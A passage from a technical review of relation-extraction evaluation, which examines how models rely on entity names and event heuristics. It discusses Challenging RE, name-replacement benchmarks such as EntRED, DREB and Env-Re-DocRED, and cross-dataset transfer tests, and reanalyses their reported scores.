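A test set made entirely of new names would expose the first shortcut but not the second, which shows up only if the test set includes labels for the two cross pairs.

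Both shortcuts could operate in the swapped Kill sentences. Since both arguments are people, the event-plus-type heuristic accepts both directions, and a model that followed it would output two triples per sentence. SpERT's precision and recall imply that it outputs about 1.1, so it usually predicts only one direction, more often the one from before the swap. This fits a bias from the names better than the heuristic.

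### Collecting sentences that break the heuristics

Rosenman and colleagues needed real sentences in which the event-plus-type heuristic fails. They used a classifier's own suspicious answers to find them.

1. They trained a classifier based on SpanBERT on TACRED and ran it over more than 10 million sentences from English Wikipedia.
2. They kept sentences with at least two pairs whose types fit the same relation, if the classifier had predicted that relation for both pairs. At least one of the two predictions is probably wrong.
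3. They drew 100 of these sentences at random for each of 30 relations, and two of the authors labelled every pair by hand, deciding only whether the relation holds.

The result, Challenging RE, has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 labelled pairs. The relation holds for 4,819 of the pairs and does not hold for 6,025. In 57% of the sentences, the relation holds for one pair and not for another.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly. The first four rows are classifiers trained on TACRED, and the last three are question-answering models.

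| | Relation holds | Relation does not hold | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| BERT | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| KnowBERT | 84.2 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 82.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 |
| SpanBERT, question answering | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| BERT, question answering | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| ALBERT, question answering | 71.5 | 78.3 | 75.3 |

SpanBERT's 42.5% makes the problem look worse than it is, because Rosenman and colleagues chose the sentences by looking for ones SpanBERT probably got wrong. The other three classifiers are a fairer test, and they still wrongly accept more than a third of the pairs for which the relation doesn't hold. But a model that used only the event-plus-type heuristic would accept nearly all such pairs in sentences that state the relation, so these classifiers must often check the arguments, though not reliably. Because the set contains only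 hard sentences, we can't use it to estimate how often the error occurs in ordinary text.

### Asking questions instead of choosing labels

The question-answering models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. To test whether Mark founded a company, Rosenman and colleagues asked the model who founded the company and what Mark founded. They counted the relation as present if either answer matched the argument left out of its question. For John in the example above, the question would be when John was born, which the sentence doesn't answer.

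The question-answering models reject more false pairs than the classifiers do, but they also miss more true ones. With BERT, the two effects nearly cancel out, and overall accuracy is 67.4% for question answering and 67.1% for classification. With SpanBERT, question answering does much better than classification, but the selection of sentences put only the SpanBERT classifier at a disadvantage. The evidence that question answering links relations to arguments better is therefore weaker than it appears in the table.

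Cohen, Rosenman and Goldberg (2020), in *Supervised Relation Classification as Two-way Span-Prediction*, turned the TACRED training examples into questions. Their BERT model judged 72.5% of the true pairs and 75.0% of the false pairs correctly, beating the BERT classifier on both. Part of this gain may come from model size, since they used BERT-large and the classifier used BERT-base. Their ALBERT model reached 81.2% and 79.5%, which is about ten points better on the true pairs than the ALBERT model trained on SQuAD and about the same on the false ones.

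Training to find the missing argument probably helps because the model has to select particular words. A classifier can label most TACRED examples correctly without identifying which person a date belongs to.

### Labelling every pair in a sentence

Rosenman and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on TACRED plus half of Challenging RE, which adds 5,504 examples, equal to 8% of the original training set. They tested on the other half. SpanBERT's accuracy on pairs without the relation rose from 41.6% to 83.4%, while its accuracy on pairs with the relation fell only from 89.5% to 85.7%. KnowBERT and RoBERTa also reached about 83% on pairs without the relation, and BERT reached 72.7%.

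The heuristic therefore came largely from the training data, and a modest number of the right examples removed much of it. But both halves come from the same collection procedure, so the gain could be smaller on confusing sentences collected another way.

SpanBERT's F1 on the TACRED test set barely changed, from 70.8 to 71.0, even though the model made about 70% fewer errors on false pairs in Challenging RE. TACRED has too few such pairs for the improvement to show.

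Rosenman and colleagues recommend that test sets, and ideally training sets, include all relevant pairs in every sentence. Where this is too expensive, annotators who label one pair should at least label the other pairs with the same entity types in that sentence.

*FREDA* (Strobl, Trabelsi and Zaïane, 2022) presents a dataset that draws positive and negative examples from the same sentences. One sentence describes Princess Alberta as a daughter of Queen Victoria and Prince Albert. For the child_of relation, it gives two positive pairs, Alberta with each parent. The other four ordered pairs, such as Victoria as the child of Alberta or of Albert, automatically become negative examples. The 10,022 sentences yield 11,160 positive and 232,678 negative examples.

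Strobl and colleagues tested their models on the seven relations that FREDA and Challenging RE define in the same way. Their models had higher precision than KnowBERT trained on TACRED (0.83 against 0.63) and a higher F1 (0.79 against 0.73), but lower recall (0.76 against 0.87). Higher precision would be expected if the models had learned to reject the wrong pairs. The comparison also favours FREDA because its sentences come from Wikipedia, like those in Challenging RE, while TACRED's come from news and web text.

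The extra labels need not take long to add. Two annotators took 9 and 12 seconds per sentence with FREDA's tool, which marks most names in advance, and 23 and 33 seconds with BRAT, a widely used annotation program.

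## Replacing the names and keeping the sentence

Researchers can replace the names in a test sentence with other real names and leave the rest unchanged. If a sentence states that Anna Berg has lived in Turin since 2015, a version with Mark Silva and Porto still states the lives_in relation. A model that infers the relation from the context should give the same answer for both. Unlike swapping the two names, this method also tests relations that have no direction, and unlike hiding the names, it avoids giving a trained model an input unlike anything in its training data.

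The answer may change for several reasons. The model may have relied on a training fact about Berg, or on something it learned about Berg or Turin in pretraining. The new names may suggest a different relation, or the model may not recognise an unusual name as a person's. The new sentence may also no longer support the label, in which case a changed answer isn't a model error. Four benchmarks use different methods to choose the new names, which affects how much each cause contributes to the fall in the score.

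### What a replacement has to preserve

Replacing names is a fair test only if the label is still correct afterwards. The new sentence can be false. Lee and colleagues, who built one of the four benchmarks, point out that an ideal system should extract a triple about a United States president called Christopher if a text mentions one. But the words around the names must still state the relation, and whether they do depends on what kind of entities the new names refer to.

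Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, give the example "He lives in Italy", which states a country of residence. Replacing Italy with a city changes the correct label to city of residence, but the test counts a model that changes its answer as wrong. When they deliberately used names of a different type on TACRED, this happened in 1% to 7% of the new sentences, depending on the relation.

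Replacing a name with another of the same broad type, such as person or organisation, can still suggest a different relation. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) replaces names in REFinD, a financial dataset with separate labels for employees of universities and of other organisations. In a sentence about a company officer certifying a quarterly report, the procedure replaced the company's name with "Roosevelt Institute". The model predicted that the officer works for a university. This counted as an error, although a careful reader who knew only the institute's name might have given the same answer.

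Replacing names can also remove evidence in their spelling, such as the letters that an organisation's full name shares with its abbreviation. Mensah and colleagues trained two versions of LUKE to rely less on names, and these scored 10 and 13 points lower after replacement on the label for an organisation's alternate names. The lost spelling evidence probably explains part of that drop.

The dataset's annotations can also be wrong. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *EntRED*, found wrong entity spans or types in more than 10% of the TACRED test examples. One example labels Bank of America as a person, so replacing it with a name of the same type would put a person's name in a sentence about who owns a lender. They removed such examples, which is one reason their benchmark has 12,419 sentences, about 3,100 fewer than TACRED's test set.

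A manual check can measure how often automatic replacement goes wrong. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced names in question-answering passages and inspected 30 examples for each of three entity types. Their method identified the correct part of the name to change in 87% to 93% of cases and made the substitution correctly in 87% to 97%. With these error rates, some of the fall in a model's score after renaming will come from faulty test examples.

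### Drawing names until the model fails

*EntRED* is the preprint of *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, which calls its replacement procedure ENTRE. Wang, Hooi and colleagues collected 902,007 person names and 24,933 organisation names from Wikipedia to replace names in the TACRED test set. They replaced only people and organisations, because replacing entities of vaguer types, such as "miscellaneous", would often break the sentence.

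In the published version, if the model still gives the right answer after a replacement, they draw new names and try again, up to 200 times. After these replacements, LUKE's F1 on TACRED falls from 72.7 to 45.0. The paper reports this as a 44% drop, but it is 38% (27.7 / 72.7). The percentages for the other methods in the preprint's table match their scores, so 44% is probably an error.

Repeated drawing makes the score hard to interpret, because each draw gives the model another chance to make an error. Suppose a model answers each sentence correctly for 99% of possible name pairs. With one random replacement per sentence, it would get about 99% of sentences right. With 200 independent draws per sentence, it would get every draw right for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of sentences. Even with an error rate of 0.1% per draw, the search would find an error in about 18% of sentences.

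The result measures the worst case, meaning how a model does when someone searches for names that break it. Average performance on randomly drawn names would be closer to what a company filling a knowledge graph would see. The search also redraws names only when the model's answer is right, although another draw might have corrected some of the wrong answers.

If a model extracts the correct relation from a sentence in all 200 random draws of names, its error rate per draw on that sentence is very probably below 1.5%. LUKE's worst-case score of 45.0 therefore includes many relations that it extracts almost regardless of the names.

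The preprint describes a different stopping rule. The procedure shows the model only the two new names, with the sentence blanked out. If the model's answer matches the true label, the procedure draws another pair, up to 1,000 times. This removes names that give the answer away, but for some sentences it also picks names that point to a wrong answer.

In one original sentence, a finance minister signs a loan agreement with the ADF for a country's Poverty Reduction Budget Support, and the label for "ADF" and "Poverty Reduction Budget Support" is no_relation. Most pairs of organisation names probably suggest no_relation too, so the procedure keeps drawing pairs until it finds one that suggests a different relation. Here it substituted "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", and LUKE predicted that the chapter is a member of the association. The error shows that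 LUKE gave too much weight to the names, but few pairs of names would have caused it.

This rule selects for misleading names more strongly in some examples than in others. If M of the N possible name pairs suggest the true label, a draw succeeds with probability (N − M)/N, and the expected number of draws is N/(N − M). (The preprint incorrectly gives N/M.) If one pair in 40 suggests the label, about one draw is enough, and the new names are ordinary. If nine in ten do, perhaps because the other argument is a job title that isn't replaced, the procedure needs ten draws on average and keeps an unusual name.

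LUKE did much better when it also received the type of each argument, scoring 72.3 before replacement and 61.2 after, a fall of 11 points instead of 28. Explicit types may help because the model no longer has to work out that an unfamiliar Wikipedia name is a person. Another possible reason is that the names were chosen to mislead a version of LUKE without types, so they may not mislead the version with types as much.

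### One random replacement per sentence

Yan and colleagues define the average-case score for their task as the mean over five test sets, each with its own random names. A single random replacement per sentence estimates the same quantity, because lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out over thousands of sentences, but the estimate is less precise.

Mensah and colleagues followed the approach of *EntRED* and replaced names in TACRED with names from Wikipedia, but they do not describe a repeated search. Their LUKE model's score fell 7.3 points, from 71.1 to 63.8. If they did not search, random names account for about 7 of the 27.7 points lost in the original *EntRED* experiment, and the search accounts for about 20. This split is approximate because the two experiments trained LUKE separately and may have selected test sentences differently.

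The cost of new names also varied by field. LUKE lost 1.6 points on REFinD and 5.1 on BioRED, a biomedical dataset.

Another experiment suggests that the names in EntRED are especially hard for LUKE. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) used EntRED as a fixed test set for a RoBERTa classifier, whose score fell only from 71.1 to 62.3, or from 74.6 to 68.9 with types in the markers. RoBERTa and LUKE have similar scores on TACRED, so their scores should fall by similar amounts if the new names are equally hard for both.

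Nolano and colleagues varied the kind of replacement. They took the 6,277 TACRED test sentences in which both arguments have an entry in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and replaced the names with other names from TACRED, once per sentence. The table gives the F1 of LUKE and the average F1 of seven systems when both names change. The examples replace the names in "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa".

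| New names | Example | LUKE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard test set) | Leonardo da Vinci, Mona Lisa | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| From sentences with the same relation | Michelangelo, The Scream | 64.9 | 48.1 |
| Same type, from sentences with another relation | Barack Obama, Balloon Girl | 57.3 | 39.2 |
| Different type | Stratolaunch, Berlin Wall | 31.7 | 16.0 |

The paper reports an average loss of 48.5%, but that figure includes sentences where the new name has the wrong type, such as a company where a person should be, and sentences where mask tokens replace the names. With names of the right type, LUKE loses 10% to 20%. These losses are approximate because the standard score appears to come from the whole test set, which contains many pronouns.

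The difference between 64.9 and 57.3 is more useful, because both scores come from the same sentences with names of the same broad types. LUKE scores 7.6 points lower when the new names come from sentences with a different relation. Some of this drop is probably entity bias, since LUKE may have learned to link some of these names with the other relation. Finer differences in type could also explain some of the drop. For example, a school's name in a sentence about a job makes the employee_of relation look less likely.

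LUKE scored lower when Nolano and colleagues replaced only the object with names of the same type (60.7) than when they replaced only the subject (67.8). This makes sense because in TACRED the object narrows down the relation much more than the subject does. When the systems failed, they mostly answered no_relation.

### Names chosen to give little away

He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, criticise EntRED for putting no constraint on how well a new name fits its sentence. Their benchmark, DREB, takes substitutes of the same type from Wikidata and filters them in two steps:

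1. A network trained only on the name pairs and labels of the training set estimates how strongly each new pair suggests a relation. He and colleagues keep pairs with little such bias.
2. GPT-2, an early language model, computes the perplexity of each remaining sentence, and they keep the sentence with the lowest value.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a sentence of n words, the logarithm of perplexity is −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the average negative log probability of each word given the words before it. If the model gave each word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Choosing the replacement with the lowest perplexity should avoid implausible sentences, such as one in which a finance ministry borrows money for a women's association.

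The table gives F1 for LUKE and for IRE, which is Zhou and Chen's classifier with names and types in the markers.

| | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE, original names | 70.82 | 80.16 | 88.92 |
| LUKE, DREB names | 44.40 | 50.60 | 39.40 |
| IRE, original names | 71.27 | 79.36 | 87.43 |
| IRE, DREB names | 50.94 | 57.20 | 46.25 |

On TACRED, LUKE's performance falls about as far as on EntRED, although He and colleagues chose the names without testing them on LUKE. Their filter rejects names that would help a model, so DREB should be harder than a version with randomly chosen names. A pair of names with "little bias" may be uninformative, with all relations about equally likely, or it may suggest a wrong relation. Both kinds give the true label a low probability, and He and colleagues do not say how they tell them apart. The difference matters because misleading names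 add a new difficulty, beyond removing the help a model could get from names.

He and colleagues check the quality of DREB in two ways, neither of which tests whether the labels are still correct. They show that its relations have the same distribution as in the original data, which is guaranteed because each new sentence keeps its old label, right or wrong. They also convert the sentences into vectors, reduce these to two dimensions and show that old and new sentences largely overlap in the plot. A new sentence can fall within this overlap even if it no longer states the relation in its label.

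LUKE loses 49.5 points on Re-TACRED, and label errors may account for some of that loss. The dataset has a label for two mentions of the same person, such as a name and a pronoun. Replacing them with two different people's names would make the label false, and He and colleagues don't mention handling such pairs differently. But bad labels can't explain most of the fall. After training with replaced names, using a method called MixDebias, IRE scored 82.17 on the same test sentences, so most of the answers are still recoverable. LUKE's low score must therefore come largely from its original training.

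### Renaming whole documents

In a longer text, an entity may appear several times under different names, and a careless replacement would make it look like two entities. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, handle this with four steps:

1. Link each entity in the document to its entry in Wikidata.
2. Look up its specific type there. The band Westlife, for example, is a boy band.
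3. Find other entries of the same type that have at least as many alternative names as the document uses for the original.
4. Choose one at random and replace each form of the name with a different form of the new one. If the document calls a record label both Sony Music and Sony, it might become Matador Records and Matador.

Simple rules changed the dates and numbers. The procedure replaced the names of about 93% of the entities in the test documents. Meng and colleagues ran it five times on each document with different random choices, so their benchmarks, Env-DocRED and Env-Re-DocRED, measure average-case performance.

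The types are specific for record labels and boy bands, but Wikidata classes nearly every individual person as "human". A singer can therefore become a general, and a woman the text calls "she" can receive a man's name. The procedure also replaces each entity separately, so a city and its country may become a city and an unrelated country. After such a change, the sentence "Stockholm is the capital of Sweden" still states the same relation, but it can conflict with a model's general knowledge.

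Meng and colleagues tested three systems, each with BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. Replacing the entity names lowered F1 by 21% to 31%. NCRL, the best system on Re-DocRED, dropped from an F1 of 79.3 to 57.0.

Nearly all of the loss was in recall. For the BERT version of NCRL on Re-DocRED, recall fell from 65.5% to 37.3%, while precision fell only from 84.6% to 81.5%. Randomly drawn names usually don't suggest any relation, whereas some names in EntRED and DREB suggest a wrong one. The systems seem to need some support from the names before they extract a relation.

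Replacing the names lowered NCRL's F1 from 71.6 to 42.5 on relations whose two names never occur in the same sentence, and from 76.4 to 59.9 on relations within a sentence. To find a relation across sentences, a system has to combine several statements, and knowing the entities lets it skip some of that work. F1 also fell more in documents with more entities. On Re-DocRED, each additional entity lowered F1 by 0.24 points with the original names and 0.69 with the new ones.

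Some of the lost recall may come from labels that no longer hold. Suppose a text mentions Turin in one paragraph and Italy in another, without stating that Turin is in Italy. DocRED's rules exclude outside knowledge, but an annotator could easily mark the relation anyway. If Turin becomes Graz and Italy becomes Peru, nobody could extract the relation. Meng and colleagues were surprised that the relative fall is larger on Re-DocRED, which has more than twice as many triples per document. Such labels would fit that result, though Meng and colleagues did not check the labels by hand. Even so, at least half of NCRL's loss on Re-DocRED isn't due to missing evidence, because training on renamed documents (their EVRT method) raised its score on the new documents to 68.9.

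### Familiar names and famous names

The new names in these documents are less familiar from training and less famous. To separate these two factors, Meng and colleagues follow Yan and colleagues in distinguishing statistical clues in the labelled data from general knowledge about an entity, which comes mostly from pretraining.

They measure general knowledge by an entity's popularity, which is the number of Wikidata relations that involve it. For clues from the labelled data, they count the entity mentions in the test set that also occur in the training set.

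| | Re-DocRED | Env-Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of entities | 81 | 13 |
| Mentions that occur in the training set | 27.3% | 6.9% |

Both numbers fall sharply, so the experiment can't show which matters more. To find out, one would have to change them separately, for example by using famous names that don't occur in the training set and obscure names that do. Meng and colleagues did not do this.

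Their table allows a rough bound on how much of the fall in recall familiarity can explain. If the familiarity of the two names in a pair were independent, the share of pairs with at least one name from training would fall from 47% to 13%, or 34 points. Recall fell by 28 points. For familiarity to explain all of this, recall on the affected pairs would have to fall by about 83 points, which is not believable for a system with an overall recall of 65.5%. Familiar names such as countries probably occur in more facts than the average name, but even with the figures for places alone, the required fall would be 69 points.

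The results for two prompted language models also suggest that pretraining matters. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo one or three example documents with their triples, followed by the test document.

| | Re-DocRED | Env-Re-DocRED | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one example | 13.7 | 10.8 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three examples | 16.0 | 13.0 | 19% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, one example | 28.4 | 21.6 | 24% |
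| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 32.4 | 23.1 | 29% |

These models were not trained on the labelled documents for this experiment, yet with three examples GPT-4 lost about the same proportion of its score as the best trained system (28%). Fine-tuning on DocRED therefore cannot explain GPT-4's loss, which may come from knowledge of famous entities or from sentences that the replacement made harder. The exact percentages are uncertain because the scores are low and Meng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only a fifth of the documents to save money. DocRED's texts come from Wikipedia, so the models may also have seen them in pretraining.

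### Substitutes from a masked language model

Lee and colleagues built the fourth benchmark from the NYT and WebNLG test sets without a list of real entities. They replaced names one word at a time, hiding each word and using a masked language model to predict a new one. When the model's vocabulary split a word into pieces, they instead chose one of the words with the closest GloVe vectors.

They made four versions of each test sentence: one where both new names occur in the training set, one where neither does, one where only the subject does, and one where only the object does. When no substitute of the required kind was available, they kept the original name. The resulting NYT test set has 20,000 sentences, and only 5.76% of its triples are seen in training.

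Some of the new sentences are good. For example, "Populous was the architect of 3Arena in Dublin" becomes a sentence in which Monolith is the architect of Trinity in Miami. But a word-by-word substitute may not be a name at all, and Lee and colleagues chose the substitutes for different entities independently, so the combination may make little sense. They argue that a system should not depend on whether a text is true. That justifies using false statements about plausible entities, but it doesn't justify using strings that a human reader wouldn't recognise as entities. Such strings are a problem because these systems must find the names themselves before they can relate them.

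On NYT, TPLinker's score falls from 92.4 to 30.0, and CasRel and PRGC also score near 30. On WebNLG, TPLinker's score falls from 89.0 to 50.1.

The scores from the rearranged split show how much of this to expect from new facts alone. For NYT, weighting TPLinker's scores there on seen, partly seen and unseen triples by the shares in the replaced test set gives:

0.058 × 83.3 + 0.463 × 66.7 + 0.479 × 46.8 = 58.1

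The same calculation gives an expected score of 54.3 for WebNLG. TPLinker is only 4 points below the expected score on WebNLG, but 28 points below it on NYT. Odd substitutes could lower the score on both datasets, so they don't easily explain why the gap is larger on NYT.

Replacing names probably lowers scores more on NYT than on WebNLG, because NYT was labeled by distant supervision. Once the names change, knowledge of the original entities no longer helps a model predict the many NYT triples that their sentences don't state. WebNLG probably has few such triples, because people wrote its sentences to fit the triples.

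Yan and colleagues found the same contrast in reading comprehension. Replacing names with others from the same test set lowered a BERT model's score by 2.5 points on SQuAD, where people marked the answers, and by 14.4 points on TriviaQA, which uses distant supervision. Because the replacements introduced no new names, unfamiliar strings can't explain the larger drop on TriviaQA. The result suggests that training on noisy labels makes models rely on information they have learned about particular entities.

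### How much of each fall comes from names seen in training

The table compares each fall with a rough upper estimate of the part that training names or facts can explain.

| Test | System | F1 before and after | Fall | Due to training names or facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntRED | LUKE | 72.7, 45.0 | 27.7 | up to 7 |
| DREB, TACRED | LUKE | 70.8, 44.4 | 26.4 | up to 7 |
| Env-Re-DocRED | NCRL | 79.3, 57.0 | 22.3 | about a third |
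| Replaced NYT | TPLinker | 92.4, 30.0 | 62.4 | up to 34 |
| Replaced WebNLG | TPLinker | 89.0, 50.1 | 38.9 | up to 35 |

The 7-point limit for EntRED and DREB comes from Mensah and colleagues' experiment, where LUKE lost 7 points when the new names removed all overlap with the training set. That loss also includes the effect of removing general knowledge and clear type cues. The true figure may be close to zero, since Zhou and Chen's classifier did no worse on TACRED examples whose names are absent from training. The other 20 points or so come mainly from how the benchmarks select the new names. They are evidence that names can mislead LUKE, including names it never saw in the labelled data, but not that its TACRED score depends on remembered facts.

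For Env-Re-DocRED, the estimate assumes that recall falls by about 30 points on pairs that no longer contain a familiar name. The 30 points are the gap between TPLinker's F1 on seen and partly seen triples in the original NYT test set. Since 34% of pairs are affected, overall recall would fall by about 10 points, roughly a third of the 28 points that NCRL lost. Pretraining knowledge, harder sentences and faulty labels would have to explain the rest.

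Memory of training facts matters most on NYT and WebNLG, whose original test sets mostly repeat training facts. The 34 points on NYT are the difference between TPLinker's original score and the 58.1 expected from the new mix of triples. In the sifting experiment, having the fact in the training data explained only about two thirds of the gap on NYT, so it would account for about 23 of the 34 points. It explained the whole gap on WebNLG, so nearly all of TPLinker's fall there could come from facts it had seen.

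## Testing on a different dataset

Rebuilding a split or replacing names changes the facts a model is tested on, but the training and test data still come from one dataset, with the same annotation rules and mistakes. A model can therefore score well by learning how one group of annotators labelled one kind of text. Training on one dataset and testing on another removes that advantage. It should also remove most repeated facts, because two datasets rarely cover the same people.

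Testing on a different dataset is difficult because the label definitions, annotation rules, text style and share of no_relation pairs all change at once. Scores differ between datasets even for a system that has no training names to memorize. In *Comparative analysis of five protein-protein interaction corpora*, RelEx, which applies rules to parsed sentences, has an F1 of 41 on one collection and 77 on another.

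Part of that difference comes from the share of positive examples. If a fraction p of the candidate pairs interact, a program that accepts every pair has precision p, recall 1 and F1 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.29 for a collection with p = 0.17 and 0.67 for one with p = 0.5. Airola, Pyysalo and colleagues (2008), in *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction*, trained and tested one method within each of the same five collections. Its F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.77, but the probability that it ranked a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, which doesn't depend on p, ranged only from 80% to 85%.

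A model's drop in performance from its own test set to another one is a poor measure of transfer. A better measure compares models trained on different data on the same test set.

### Biographical relations in three datasets

Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, ran tests that allow this comparison. They chose biographical relations, such as a person's children or place of birth, because TACRED and NYT have few others in common. Their three datasets are:

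- TACREV, the corrected version of the human-labelled TACRED, which they call TACRED-RE.
- NYT, with its distantly supervised labels.
- Biographical, a set of Wikipedia sentences that its makers labelled mostly automatically, by matching names with facts in Wikidata and another database.

Arzt and colleagues read examples of each relation and mapped the labels onto one another by hand. Twelve TACREV labels became six NYT labels, including no_relation. For example, TACREV's city, state and country of birth all became place of birth. Only four labels occur in all three datasets: children, place of birth, place of death and no_relation. Arzt and colleagues also dropped NYT sentences with more than one relation and removed negative examples until these made up about half of each dataset. That left about 27,000 examples from TACREV, 20,000 from Biographical and 10,000 from NYT.

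They fine-tuned two models on each dataset, DeBERTa-v3-large (a BERT-style encoder with 304 million parameters) and LLaMA 3.1 8B (a text-generating language model with 8 billion). They also prompted LLaMA without fine-tuning, giving it the list of relations and either no examples or five. The table shows macro F1 for the fine-tuned models. Unlike the usual TACRED score, it counts no_relation as a label.

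| Test set | Model | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on TACREV | Trained on NYT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT, six labels | DeBERTa | 81 | 53 | – |
| | LLaMA | 87 | 62 | – |
| TACREV, six labels | DeBERTa | 72 | – | 26 |
| | LLaMA | 82 | – | 45 |
| Biographical, four labels | DeBERTa | 80 | 62 | 48 |
| | LLaMA | 79 | 69 | 30 |

In every row, the model trained on the test set's own dataset scores highest, by 10 to 49 points. A high score on the dataset a model was trained on does not show that it will do well on another. LLaMA's best such score is 87, on NYT, but the same model scores 45 on TACREV, which is worse than the 58 LLaMA scores there with a prompt and no fine-tuning.

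Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *R1-RE*, found the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on SemEval in two ways, then tested it on SemEval and on a private dataset about mental illness, which has different relations. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 92.4% accuracy on SemEval and 49.8% on the private dataset. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reasoning its way to the right label, gave 91.8% and 65.8%. The SemEval scores are less than a point apart, so testing on SemEval alone would not have shown which model transfers better.

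The large gaps in Arzt and colleagues' table are convincing, but some of the smaller ones depend on a handful of sentences. After training on TACREV, LLaMA beats DeBERTa on NYT by nine points, nearly all of them from the religion relation. Judging by the recall figures, the test set has only five religion examples, of which LLaMA found four and DeBERTa one. LLaMA transfers worse than DeBERTa from NYT to Biographical, by 18 points. Arzt and colleagues suggest this is because larger models overfit more to noisy labels, but about 14 of those points come from the children relation, which seems to have only nine test examples.

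### Labels that don't carry over

The scores for single relations are more informative. For place of birth, LLaMA trained on TACREV has an F1 of 82 on Biographical and 4 on NYT. The model and the relation are the same in both tests, so the gap must come from the test data.

Many NYT sentences labeled place of birth don't support that label. One says that Henryk Tomaszewski died at home in Warsaw, and another describes Arne Duncan as the chief executive of Chicago's public schools. The TACREV-trained model predicted no_relation for Duncan, which fits the text but counts as an error under the label. Place of birth alone accounts for more than a third of the gap between 87 and 62 on NYT.

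A model can even get a higher transfer score by using the shortcut. On the four labels that all three datasets share, LLaMA scores 65 on NYT after training on Biographical, but only 55 after training on TACREV. In the Duncan sentence, the Biographical-trained model predicted place of birth, which matched the label. Since the sentence gives no evidence of a birth, the model must have relied on the names, using either their types or something it had learned about Duncan. When both datasets take their labels from databases, a transfer test can't expose a shortcut that raises scores on both.

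Arzt and colleagues looked for other causes by reading a random sample of 30 errors by the fine-tuned LLaMA models. They don't report how often each cause occurred.

TACREV and Biographical give each example one entity pair and one label. One TACREV sentence describes a woman who was born and reared in Baltimore. The label is city of birth, so a model that answers city of residence is marked wrong, even though the sentence also supports that answer. Models also assigned relations to the wrong pair. One NYT sentence mentions a resident of Bridgehampton who died in San Francisco, and the model labelled the two places with place of death. This is the event heuristic that Rosenman and colleagues described.

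Biographical has no clear negative class. Its nearest equivalent to no_relation is Other, which was meant for relations outside the dataset's list but also contains pairs with no relation at all. One sentence labelled Other states that Ida Freund was born in Austria, although birthplace is on the list.

Human-labelled data can also have labels that need outside knowledge. For example, a TACREV sentence may not reveal whether "New York" is the city or the state. In another TACREV example, a man named Gross was sent to Cuba as a spy, and the label is that he lived there. A model trained on NYT predicted no_relation, which is defensible.

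Nearly all the arguments in NYT are proper names. In TACREV, 17% of the heads are pronouns and 17% of the tails are common nouns, so a model trained on NYT has seen almost no arguments of these kinds. TACREV's arguments are also further apart, at about 12 tokens compared with 8 in NYT. Most of NYT's examples of the religion relation are about Islam.

The last cause fits the errors of the NYT-trained models, which are mostly no_relation answers. On TACREV, LLaMA finds only 31% of the residence relations and 14% of the children relations, but when it predicts them, it is right 71% and 100% of the time, respectively.

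### Similar vocabulary did not help

Arzt and colleagues also measured how much vocabulary the datasets share for each relation. Biographical shares more words with NYT than with TACREV, yet the models trained on TACREV do better on Biographical. They conclude that label quality matters more for transfer than lexical similarity does.

The evidence for this is thin because the two training sets being compared also differ in other ways. The TACREV sample is nearly three times as large as the NYT one and has more varied sentences. Shared vocabulary is also different from the overlap that matters for retention, since two datasets can use the same words for births and deaths without mentioning any of the same people. The result does suggest that a model needs more than familiar wording to do well on a new dataset.

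### From Wikipedia to biomedical text

Few-shot tests avoid part of the label problem because they define each relation by example. In a five-way one-shot test, each question gives the model one labelled sentence for each of five relations that did not occur in training. The model must choose which of the five a new sentence expresses, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The model that Peng and colleagues used turns every sentence into a vector and picks the relation whose example is most similar to the new sentence.

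*FewRel 2.0* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two candidate relations. One labelled sentence says that ribavirin remains essential in treating chronic hepatitis C (may_treat), and the other says that boys with Prader-Willi syndrome often have an undescended testicle (manifestation_of). The sentence to classify says that thiabendazole was effective against a strongyloides infection. A reader can choose may_treat from the two names alone if they know that thiabendazole is a drug, but otherwise they need the sentence.

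Gao and colleagues built the test set from biomedical abstracts, with 25 relations and 100 sentences for each. Models train on Wikipedia sentences from FewRel. No test relation occurs in training, so models cannot have memorised any test triple. Peng and colleagues ran BERT on both test sets with three kinds of input: the full sentence, only the context, and only the entity names.

| Input | Wikipedia test | Biomedical test | Fall |
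|---|---|---|---|
| Names and context | 91.1% | 74.6% | 16.5 |
| Context only | 86.6% | 68.3% | 18.3 |
| Names only | 70.1% | 31.6% | 38.5 |

A model given only the entity names scores 50 points above chance on Wikipedia and 12 on biomedical text. Yet the context-only model, which never sees the names, fell slightly further than the full-input model. The advantage of full input over context alone grew from 4.5 points to 6.3, and it also grew in the three other settings, which used ten relations, five examples per relation, or both. By this comparison, almost none of the full-input model's 16.5-point fall is due to names. The fall must come from causes that also affect the context-only model, such as unfamiliar scientific prose and relations that are harder to tell apart.

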